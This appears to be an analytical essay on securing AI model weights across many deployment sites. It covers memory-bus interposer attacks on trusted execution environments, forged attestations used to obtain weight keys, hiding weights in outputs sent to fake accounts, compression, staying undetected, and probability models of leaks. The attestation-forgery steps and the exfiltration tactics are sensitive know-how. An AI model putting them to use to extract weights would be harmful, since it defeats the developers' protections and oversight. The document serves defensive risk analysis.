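Confidential computing is supposed to close these routes, even to the machine's owner. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that an owner could use to get around it cheaply.

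All three exploit the way server processors encrypt their main memory. This memory is on separate boards that plug into the motherboard, and the processor encrypts data on its way there. It must do this at hundreds of gigabytes per second, so the manufacturers chose a fast, deterministic method in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If the value 7 at a certain address always turns into "X9", somebody who can watch the wires and has seen the machine write a 7 there once will recognise every later 7 at that address without breaking the encryption.

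The researchers built interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory board and its slot, to watch the wires. WireTap's interposer only records traffic. The attackers write known values, record the ciphertexts and build a dictionary matching the two. TEE.fail does the same on newer machines. Battering RAM's interposer also makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can move encrypted data from a protected program into their own program and have the processor decrypt it.

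| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Cost of equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What they obtained | The key that signs a machine's attestations | Protected memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD | The Intel key that vouches for attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

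The costs and results for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and says the attack affects nearly all commercially available server hardware of this type.

Chuang and colleagues built their setup for attacking the memory connection from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The equipment fits within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives an amateur, although inventing the method took skills that few amateurs have. People had put the cost of the setup for an earlier attack at around $170,000, which had suggested that only wealthy attackers needed to be taken seriously. That attack, described by Lee, Jung and colleagues in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), used patterns of memory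 addresses to infer what a protected program was doing.

The attacks are also quick. WireTap obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. The machine's owner can meet that requirement by installing a kernel of their choice, while an intruder would first have to break into the existing one.

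A dictionary of ciphertexts works best on data with few possible values. It would probably be impractical for reading terabytes of weights, but it is enough to recover a signing key. In the TEE.fail attack, the signing program looks up entries in a small table, and a temporary secret number determines which ones. The attacker uses the interposer to identify the sequence of entries and work out the secret number, then needs only one signature to calculate the permanent key. None of the three attacks reads the weights in the GPU's own memory.

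### One stolen signing key

A signing key contains nothing of the model, but a thief can use it to ask the developer for the weights. The developer's key server relies on a signature to tell it that a machine has a genuine chip and runs approved software. With a stolen key, the exchange goes like this:

1. The thief has taken the signing key from a genuine, fully updated processor.
2. He connects an ordinary computer, with no hardware protection, to the developer's key server and asks for the key to the weights.
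3. The server sends a fresh random number. The false machine signs it, together with the digest of the approved software, which it isn't running.
4. The signature is valid and the digest is correct, so the server sends the decryption key in a form that the false machine can open.
5. The thief decrypts the weights on a computer that he fully controls.

The random number gives no protection against a thief who can sign new attestations.

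Intel gives each processor its own key, the kind of separation Biddle recommended for secrets in 2002, so one leak compromises only one chip's identity. But Keysight points out that the server checking a signature cannot detect that the signing key was stolen. If the developer accepts every genuine Intel chip, one compromised chip is enough, even if it comes from outside the developer's sites. The thief can buy a used server and extract its key at home. Keysight calls this a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack, although at this point the thief has only a false identity that works everywhere and has not yet stolen the content.

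A developer might have 50 sites, each with good locks and honest staff. If its key server accepts any genuine chip, a thief can ignore all 50, because the server will send the key to a machine in the thief's garage. Better guards or staff at those sites would make no difference.

The thief also needs the encrypted file and a way to contact the key server as if he were a legitimate site. A customer has both. An outsider would have to steal a copy of the file and probably a password or network credential, which is harder but still ordinary hacking.

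Chuang and colleagues showed that the attack works on deployed systems. They could sign false reports for Intel's protection on any processor. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without having to break the GPU. In one case, this let a front end for a language model pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while running with no protection. Google's on-premises Gemini service also relies on attestation, but it was not among the deployments they listed, and Google may check more than a chip's signature.

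The obvious remedy is to accept only particular chips. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a machine is in a known cloud building, or keep a list of processors in secure places and refuse the rest. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines. Such a list makes a key from a second-hand server useless, so a thief has to get past the locks and guards around a listed processor to attack it. A thief who has a listed processor in his own building can still attack it.

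### What the manufacturers replied

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had written in 2021, and that it would not enter them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against attacks that manipulate memory addresses, as Battering RAM does. It also advised anyone who relies on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the third attack, added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected processors and left the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise said that physical attacks were out of scope and that the company planned no mitigations.

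NVIDIA seems to make a similar exclusion for its GPUs. Chutes, a company that sells GPU computing, says NVIDIA's threat model excludes interposers on the connections between GPUs, which in one configuration carry unencrypted data.

A software update won't fix the problem. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a fix needs new hardware. Manufacturers did patch an earlier attack, BadRAM, which used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek. Their patch looked for suspicious memory addresses at start-up, but Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally then and redirects addresses only afterwards.

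The manufacturers' position is consistent, and it is reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, where an outsider would have trouble getting physical access to a server. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about guarded buildings. But a developer that sends weights to a customer wants the hardware to protect them from that customer, and the manufacturers have said that it doesn't protect against someone willing to open the case. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services, which had adopted the technology so that nobody would have to trust the operator.

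Physical security may not be enough to protect the weights. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, a generation from 2021. It exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run the attacker's code on a small processor that sits inside the chip and handles its secrets. A second flaw then exposes the seed from which the chip's attestation key is derived. The attacker probably still needs high privileges on the machine but doesn't need physical access, so a dishonest administrator at a partner cloud could perhaps carry out the attack remotely. New firmware may fix such flaws, but it can't replace a chip's permanent seed once that seed has leaked.

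### Getting terabytes out

A customer who has forged an attestation already has the encrypted file in his building, so he can decrypt it there and carry the weights out on a drive. An outside thief targeting the developer's data centre has to get them out through a monitored network.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long this takes. They imagine an intruder who has already reached the plaintext weights on a server that answers the public's requests. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic and permits only normal answers, so the thief opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers he receives. The number of days he needs is

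T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits a user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each (28.8 trillion bits), at most 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of at most a tenth. For the compressed case they divide the size by 32. With the upper limits for accounts and hidden data, the formula gives these times:

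| What each user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compressing the model shortens every theft by the same factor, but adding one image a day to what the service sends its users saves the thief more time. The table assumes 200,000 fake accounts, which would be hard to get. With 2,000, every theft in the table takes a hundred times longer, and stealing the compressed model through text and images takes a year.

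A shorter theft gives the defender less time to notice. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the intruder each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the theft through text and images succeeds 89 per cent of the time without compression, and compression has little left to improve. Suppose instead, as an illustration, that the defender has a 2 per cent chance per day:

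Without compression: 0.98^118 ≈ 9 per cent

With compression: 0.98^3.7 ≈ 93 per cent

So compression makes the most difference against a defender who is fairly good at noticing intruders but not very quick. The real value of p is unknown, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a thief who sends more data per day is easier to detect.

A thief may be able to compress a model further than the companies that serve it. Companies already serve models compressed by a factor of two or four, but they need a version that runs fast, while a thief can accept a file that is unusable until he repairs it. Brown and colleagues grouped neighbouring weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry from a short list of typical patterns, and repeated this on the errors that remained. They then reconstructed the weights and trained the damaged model for a while to restore its performance.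 They tested two small open models from the Qwen2 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Exam score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
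| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, which the paper rounds up to 16 times compression. This was after repair training on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of what its developer had used. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the remaining ability came from the compressed weights.

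The larger model did much worse. At 11 times compression it lost 22 points, half of its advantage over guessing. This may be because it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. Even so, the experiments demonstrate low-compute, near-lossless compression only for a very small model. The paper's claim that larger models may be easier to compress, with a possible factor of 160 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. The experiments did not include repairing that model and testing its performance. The time estimates also assume a factor of 32, slightly more than the strongest compression tested.

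Compression also helps a thief less if the developer already serves a compressed model, because going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only about three and a half times smaller. On this evidence, compression by a factor of around ten seems plausible for a thief who can carry out the repair, and a factor of a hundred is conjecture. Even a factor of ten would cut the extraction time from 118 days to about 12.

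Brown and colleagues also looked for ways to hinder a thief. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also considered a server that keeps rearranging its weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found that an attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model that way looked much harder.

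### Limits on outgoing data

The simplest defence is to limit how much data can leave the site. If 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the total is 24 trillion bits, only a little less than the size of the whole model. The limit still works because the thief has a tiny share of that traffic, with 0.2 per cent of the accounts and a tenth of each answer. Without the limit, the thief could send the model file out directly over a fast connection in hours.

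A limit on outgoing data should work even better at a small customer site. A hypothetical site with 1,000 users who each read ten pages a day has to send out 30 megabytes of text daily. At that rate, extracting the same 3.6-terabyte model would take more than 300 years, even if every outgoing bit were stolen data.

A limit on outbound data is usually a setting or a device on the network, and the customer controls the network at the site. He can raise the limit, plug in another cable or attach a drive. An air gap is the strictest possible limit against someone on the internet, but it doesn't stop the people in the room. The developer could build the limit into the software inside the trusted execution environment, where the customer can't alter it unless he breaks the environment. But a customer who can forge an attestation doesn't have to run that software.

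An employee with physical access to the developer's own data centre can also bypass the network, so Brown and colleagues exclude such employees from their model. In its own data centre, the developer can at least search bags, lock the server cabinets and require two people to be present.

### Remaining unnoticed

A server that only answers requests is fairly easy to monitor because it does the same job all day, so unusual connections stand out. But its workload varies with demand, and an intruder can hide activity in that variation. Compressing the weights uses computing power on the compromised server, which might expose the intruder, though they could do it slowly, a piece at a time.

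RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Even the slow method, stealing compressed weights through text alone, would take about six months, so it could finish before anyone noticed. Many of RAND's national security experts also said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations.

When a model runs on a customer's hardware, the developer may have nobody on site to notice an attempt to extract the weights. It relies on contracts, inspections and the reports that the machine sends back. If a connected server goes offline for an hour, the customer can blame a power cut or a faulty memory board. An air-gapped server sends no reports, so the developer would have to wait for the next inspection. The customer can also buy servers of the same type to practise on, and can ruin several without the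 developer finding out, whereas each failed attempt at a developer's data centre risks setting off an alarm.

### Local and shared causes of a break

The chance that weights are extracted from one site in one year (a site-year) is the chance that someone seriously tries, multiplied by the chance that they get through each stage after getting through the earlier ones. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the two settings differ.

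| | Outsider at the developer's data centre | Owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a serious attempt during the year | 50% | 2% |
| Reaches the weights or their key | 10% | 50% |
| Can get a complete copy out | 40% | 100% |
| Remains unnoticed long enough | 50% | 90% |
| Extraction | 1% | 0.9% |

The developer can work on every stage at the data centre, but at the customer's site the later stages offer little resistance, so the result depends mostly on whether the customer wants to steal. If the chance of an attempt were 20 per cent instead of 2, the chance of extraction would be 9 per cent. A national laboratory or a large bank has a lot to lose if it is caught stealing, so choosing customers carefully may protect the weights better than any chip. This protection is weaker if the customer's government can order the customer to cooperate, or if the customer goes bankrupt and someone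 else takes over the servers.

Many causes of a break are local to one site, such as an administrator taking a bribe, a technician leaving an extra copy on an unprotected disk, or a customer deciding to cheat. Fixing or closing the site removes the cause, and the other sites are no weaker than before.

Other weaknesses are shared by every site that uses the same component. One example is the deterministic encryption in server processors. Another is a flaw Google found in February 2025 in how AMD's processors checked the signature on their microcode, which let an attacker load malicious microcode underneath the protection, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. The software that serves the model is usually the same at every site, and so are its bugs. The developer's key server and the employees who send out new versions can also affect all sites at once. An attacker can spread costs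 across sites too. In RAND's example, a browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it can use it again for much less.

Sites that share a weakness tend to fail together. If one cloud company runs 20 of a developer's 50 sites, for example, those 20 share its administrators and practices. The developer therefore can't calculate its total risk by treating the 50 sites as independent.

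The developer partly controls which causes are shared. If its key server accepts any genuine chip, a key stolen anywhere threatens the whole deployment. If the server accepts only listed chips and sends each one only its own site's file, a thief has to compromise a listed machine and obtain that site's file. Good locks at well-run sites then matter again, but a thief can still target the least secure site on the list.

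## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of sites

When sites fail independently, more sites mean a higher chance of a leak. Failures shared between sites complicate this relationship.

### Independent sites with the same risk

Suppose a thief has a chance p of extracting the weights from any given site in any given year. The developer has n sites and runs them for T years. If p never changes, and a break at one site has no bearing on the others, the chances multiply:

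One site holds for one year: 1 − p

All n sites hold for T years: (1 − p)^(nT)

At least one site leaks: 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The exponent nT is the number of site-years. With an invented p of 0.1 per cent and a deployment of three years, the chance of at least one leak is:

10 sites: 1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3 per cent

100 sites: 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 per cent

1,000 sites: 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95 per cent

The table adds two other invented values of p, again over three years.

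| Sites | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.99% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on n × T × p, the expected number of breaks. Having ten times as many sites has the same effect as making p ten times as high. When the expected number is small, it is a good estimate of the risk. For example, 30 site-years at 0.1 per cent give an estimated risk of 3 per cent. At higher expected numbers, the risk grows more slowly because some of the additional breaks happen to developers who have already lost the weights.

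A developer can also choose the total risk R it will accept and work out how secure each site has to be:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/(nT))

To keep the risk of a leak to 5 per cent over three years at 100 sites, the annual chance of a break at each site must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/300), or about 0.017 per cent. That is roughly one break in 5,800 site-years. With 1,000 sites, the limit falls to 0.0017 per cent.

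No developer could confirm from its own experience that it had met such a target. If the true p were ten times the target, at 0.17 per cent, 100 sites would still have a 60 per cent chance of going three years without a break.

Researchers who study accidents in biology laboratories use the same formula. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) starts from four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a p of 0.2 per cent. For ten laboratories over ten years, it calculates an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape. The chance rises to 91 per cent with a p of 2.4 per cent, which is derived from a government risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas. For 14 laboratories over five years, Klotz (2019) calculated a chance of 16 to 21 per cent from one set of incident data and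 68 to 87 per cent from another.

There is even less evidence for weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The report evidently doesn't count LLaMA, which leaked when Meta was already giving it to outside researchers.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argued that probability applies even though thieves act on purpose, because it describes the uncertainty of the system's owner, who doesn't know when the next attack will succeed. For events that happen only once, they said, probability can only mean strength of belief. They conceded that past data would hardly help anyone predict a single attack by a hostile government. But they thought the calculations were still useful for comparing designs, since one design may be better than another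 over a wide range of values for p.

### Sites with different risks

If site i has its own yearly chance pᵢ, the formula becomes

1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]^T

Take an invented deployment with 95 strong sites at 0.01 per cent and five weak ones at 2 per cent. The weak sites account for about 91 per cent of the expected breaks, and the developer's options look like this:

| What the developer does | Risk over three years |
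|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2% |
| Halves p at all 95 strong sites | 27.2% |
| Closes 50 strong sites | 27.1% |
| Halves p at the five weak sites | 16.4% |
| Closes the five weak sites | 2.8% |

Closing half of the deployment barely reduces the risk if the weak sites are in the other half. The average p, about 0.11 per cent, gives almost the right total (28.0 per cent), but the developer can't tell from it where to spend money. The example also assumes that thieves don't seek out the weak sites. If they do, those sites account for even more of the risk.

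A single weak site can account for most of the total risk, as a dispute over flu research shows. The virologist Ron Fouchier had estimated the yearly chance of an escape from his laboratory at one in a million. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, calculated that 30 laboratories as safe as that would have a 0.03 per cent chance of an escape in ten years, but he thought it highly unlikely that all 30 would be so careful. If just one of them had the ordinary yearly chance of 0.2 per cent, the ten-year chance for the whole group would be 2 per cent, more than sixty times as high.

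### A flaw that all the sites share

In *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, Marshall and Olkin (1966) modeled machines whose parts can fail together, for instance when one jet engine explodes and destroys the engine beside it. Some shocks destroy a single part and others destroy several at once. Each kind of shock arrives at random with its own average rate per year, λ, so the chance of none of that kind in T years is exp(−λT). When λ is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one such shock in a year.

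A simple model of weight leaks needs only two rates. Local breaks occur at each site at rate λ_local, and breaks of something all sites share, such as the developer's key server, occur at rate λ_shared.

No shared break in T years: exp(−Tλ_shared)

No local break at any of n sites: exp(−Tnλ_local)

No leak at all: exp(−T(λ_shared + nλ_local))

Only the local rate is multiplied by n, the number of sites. A shared break counts once, whether it opens two sites or all of them, because the thief needs only one copy of the weights.

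Suppose the shared rate is 1 per cent a year and the local rate is 0.01 per cent per site.

| Sites | Risk over three years from local breaks alone | Total risk over three years | Shared part of the combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 91% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 28% | 9% |

The two causes contribute equally when n = λ_shared ÷ λ_local, which is 100 sites here. Well below that number, adding or closing sites changes the risk little. Well above it, the risk rises with the number of sites much as it would if the sites were independent.

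A shared flaw also uses up part of the risk the developer will accept. A 5 per cent limit over three years allows a combined rate of about 1.71 per cent a year. If the shared flaw accounts for 1 percentage point of that, 100 sites have to divide the remaining 0.71, so each is allowed only 0.0071 per cent a year, compared with 0.017 per cent if there were no shared flaw. If the shared rate is above 1.71 per cent, the developer can't meet the limit even if the sites add no risk of their own.

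Constant rates are less plausible after the first break. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it. This matters less for the leaked model than for the next one, which may run on the same hardware.

### The same average risk with different totals

Suppose that p is 1 per cent at each of 100 sites. If the sites are independent, the chance of a leak within one year is

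1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

Now suppose that all 100 sites use one design, which is sound with probability 90 per cent. If it is sound, no site leaks. If it is unsound, each site has a 10 per cent chance of a break during the year. Each site's overall chance is still 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 10 per cent

The expected number of broken sites per developer is one in both cases. Among 100 developers with independent sites, about 63 lose their weights, with 1.6 broken sites each on average. Among 100 developers with a shared design, only about ten do, with ten broken sites each. The same number of breaks does less harm when concentrated among fewer developers, because any break after a developer's first releases nothing new.

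The gap widens with time. After three years, the chance of a leak is 95 per cent with independent sites but still about 10 per cent with the shared design, because an unsound design would almost certainly have failed in the first year. A first year with no known leak would therefore be strong evidence that the design was sound, if the developer could be sure of noticing a theft.

The reason is easiest to see with two sites. Let c be the covariance of their breaks, which is the chance that both break minus p². Then c is zero if the sites break independently and positive if they tend to break together.

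At least one site breaks: 2p − p² − c

Both sites break: p² + c

Suppose each of two sites has a 1 per cent chance of being broken, and a break at either one leaks the weights. If the sites are independent, the chance of a leak is 1.99 per cent and the chance that both sites break is 0.01 per cent. If the sites always break together, both chances are 1 per cent, so a leak is about half as likely as with independent sites and a double break is a hundred times as likely.

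Engineers call a system "series" if it works only while every part works, and "parallel" if it works as long as one part does. Marshall and Olkin showed that, with each part's own chance of survival held fixed, shared shocks make a two-part series system more likely to survive and a parallel one less likely. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved that for any number of "associated" parts, the chance that all survive is at least the product of their separate chances. Parts are associated, roughly, if learning that some work never makes the others less likely to work. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, their slides for a University of Oslo course, note that someone who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one.

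Sites with identical weights form a series system, because the weights stay secret only while every site is secure. If site failures are positively associated and the values of p are correct, the basic formula gives an upper bound on the chance of a leak.

But sites aren't always associated in this way. Suppose one thief picks one of the 100 sites at random each year and always succeeds. Each site again has a p of 1 per cent, yet a leak within the year is certain. At the other extreme, if all 100 sites always broke together, the risk would be 1 per cent. An average p of 1 per cent across 100 sites is therefore consistent with a total risk anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent.

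The basic formula also keeps p fixed as n grows, which assumes that more sites attract more attempts. This doesn't hold for the single thief. If the developer opened 900 more sites, the thief would still make one attempt a year, so each site's p would drop to 0.1 per cent and the total would stay the same. The assumption seems reasonable for careless technicians and dishonest customers, but less so for a foreign intelligence service with one team and one target.

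### Uniform and varied defences

Security engineers often recommend varied defences, and in many systems they are right. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers, which help computers find internet addresses. The service was meant to survive as long as one server worked. Using different software made sense, because one flaw in shared software could disable all 13 together. But the servers effectively become a series system if an attacker can corrupt the whole set by getting into just one.

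A developer with weights at many sites has to keep the model available and the weights secret. Customers can still use the model as long as one site survives, but a breach at any site leaks the weights. Using different defences at different sites can therefore make the service more dependable and the weights less secure.

Suppose the 100 sites are divided equally among several designs. Each design again has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others, and each site using an unsound design has a 10 per cent chance of a break.

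| Designs | Sites using each | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance that every design is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 20 | 37% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10 | 49% | 0.00000001% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |

The last column applies to someone who needs only one sound design to keep the service running, and variety is excellent for that purpose. But variety raises the chance of a leak, because each new design could contain a serious mistake.

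This result depends on the designs being about equally good. A single design with a 15 per cent chance of being unsound would still be safer than two designs with 10 per cent each, but one with a 25 per cent chance would not. Standardising can improve quality, since the developer can concentrate its experts and money on one design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design of this kind, a purpose-built SL5 facility with few features, whose most important parts engineers check by mathematical proof. A developer that standardises early on a mediocre product does not get that benefit. Attackers may also work harder on a design that protects everything, which would raise its chance of failing.

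The table also assumes that the first leak does all the damage. If each site held a different model, ten breaks would be much worse than one, and with a uniform design a single attack could leak all of them. Recovery is harder with one design, too. After a class break, the developer has to shut down every site or leave them all exposed while it looks for a fix. With five designs, it could move the next model to sites that the attack doesn't affect.

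Different designs may also share flaws, as do the processors from different manufacturers that encrypt memory deterministically. In that case, a second design adds less risk than the table suggests, but it is also less useful as a fallback. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for computer networks, where assuming that flaws were independent overstated how much varied software would increase an attacker's effort.

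The case for variety is much stronger inside a single site, because a thief who has to get past several layers fails if any one of them holds. Suppose each of two layers has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If they are independent, the site's p is 0.01 per cent, and 100 such sites have a total risk of about 1 per cent a year. If both layers have the same flaw, the second adds nothing and p remains 1 per cent.

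Real layers are probably somewhere in between. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes experiments with conventional software in which diverse systems failed, on average, ten to a hundred times less often. That is a large gain, but usually much smaller than independent failures would give. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million.

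A risk calculation can look reassuring because it makes overconfident assumptions about how failures depend on one another. The US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a risk of about 70 per cent over 50 years for its planned Kansas laboratory, then reduced the estimate to 0.11 per cent. Klotz and Sylvester report that a National Research Council committee rejected the lower figure, partly because of "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

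To protect weights, a developer would want the security layers at a site to differ from each other. If it finds a good combination, it can use the same one at every site.

### Sites, people, machines and copies

The formula works for any unit, as long as p is the risk for one such unit. Fouchier, for example, put the risk at one in ten million per worker per year and multiplied it by ten workers to get one in a million per year for the laboratory.

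Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled leaks only by people. He estimated how long a conspiracy could last if each member had a small yearly chance of exposing it, by accident or on purpose. He used three exposed scandals to estimate that chance at about 4 to 245 in a million. At the lowest value, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members if its risk of exposure over ten years was to stay at or below 5 per cent.

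Applied for illustration to the earlier example of 20 administrators per site, over three years, his range gives:

| Sites | Administrators | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 22% | Almost certain |

These figures are not forecasts for weights, because telling a journalist about a secret programme is very different from smuggling out terabytes of data. They also depend heavily on who is counted. For his lowest value, Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer knew about PRISM, the leaked surveillance programme. If only 3,000 had known, the value would have been ten times as high. Anyone who used his p for weights would also have to count every employee, not just the administrators.

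A more careful estimate of the risk at a site is the sum of the risks from each source. The values here are invented so that they add up to the 0.1 per cent used earlier.

| Source of risk at one site | Number | Yearly chance for each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 20 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Machines | 50 | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| Stored copies | 3 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Building and network | 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
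| Whole site | | | 0.1% |

Suppose the developer merges 100 of these sites into ten large ones. It keeps all 2,000 administrators and 5,000 machines, but each large site needs only three stored copies and one building. Someone who counts sites and leaves p unchanged would expect the three-year risk to fall from 26 per cent to 3. Adding up the sources gives

2% + 1% + 0.3% + 0.4% = 3.7% a year

or 10.5 per cent over three years. The merger helps, but much less than the number of sites suggests, because the same people and machines are still there. Counting sites works well as long as new sites resemble the old ones.

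It is also easy to count a risk twice. If p for a site already includes the risk from its 20 administrators, multiplying the number of sites by 20 counts that risk again. Stored copies also need some judgement, because an encrypted file with no key nearby adds little risk, while a forgotten plaintext backup may be the site's greatest risk.

The number of sites should include only those with a complete copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes running one model across many participants' computers, each holding a single stage, so that an attacker needs every stage. An attacker with an independent 10 per cent chance of getting each of ten stages would get the whole model with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If ten sites each had a complete copy and an independent 10 per cent chance of a break, the chance of a leak would be 65 per cent. The one-in-ten-billion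 chance may rise over time, because an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names can collect more stages.

### When a leak is certain eventually

If p stays constant, the chance of a leak approaches 100 per cent over time. For 100 sites at 0.1 per cent, it reaches one half after about seven years and 95 per cent after 30. The average wait for the first break is 1/(np), or ten years, and by then the chance of a leak is 63 per cent. Fouchier had divided one by his p and got a million years for his laboratory. Klotz pointed out that an escape would also be 63 per cent likely by then.

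If the rate changes, it has to be added up over the whole period:

Chance of no leak by year T = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

Here λ(t) is the combined rate for all sites at time t. Grimes at first mistakenly multiplied the current rate by the time elapsed, so the chance that a secret had ever come out appeared to fall as old conspirators died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the rate over time instead, and the curve no longer goes down. By the same reasoning, a developer that closes sites reduces its future risk but can't undo the risk it has already taken.

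A leak becomes certain in the long run only if the accumulated rate grows without limit. It does so if the combined rate never drops below some fixed minimum, even one as low as 0.1 per cent a year. Without such a minimum, the accumulated rate can level off, and a leak is then not certain. Each case in the table starts at 10 per cent in the first year.

| Combined rate after the first year | Risk after ten years | Risk in the long run |
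|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| Halves every year | 18% | 18% |
| Drops to zero after three years because the developer deletes every copy | 26% | 26% |

A leak can be certain eventually even if the yearly rate falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. If the rate is 10 per cent in the first year, 10/2 per cent in the second, 10/3 per cent in the third and so on, the cumulative risk approaches 100 per cent, but it takes about six trillion years to reach 95 per cent. For practical purposes, a leak becomes certain only if the rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero and the exposure continues.

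In the example with one shared design, the risk stays at 10 per cent however long the sites operate, because there is a 90 per cent chance that they can't leak at all. But real sites can also leak through dishonest employees or forgotten backups. Even a small rate of such leaks at each site would eventually push the risk towards certainty if the developer never removed the weights.

"Eventually" can refer to one model or to a developer's whole series of models. Suppose the developer uses the same 100 sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak per year, and replaces its model every three years, deleting all copies of the old one. Each model has a 26 per cent chance of leaking while in service. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one of the ten models leaks is 95 per cent.

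## How a model's value changes the effort to steal it

The formulas for many sites kept p fixed, but p rises with the model's value even if nothing changes at the site. Thieves choose what to steal, so a more valuable model attracts more of them. It also attracts thieves with more money and skill, who have more reason to try again after a failure.

### When a theft pays

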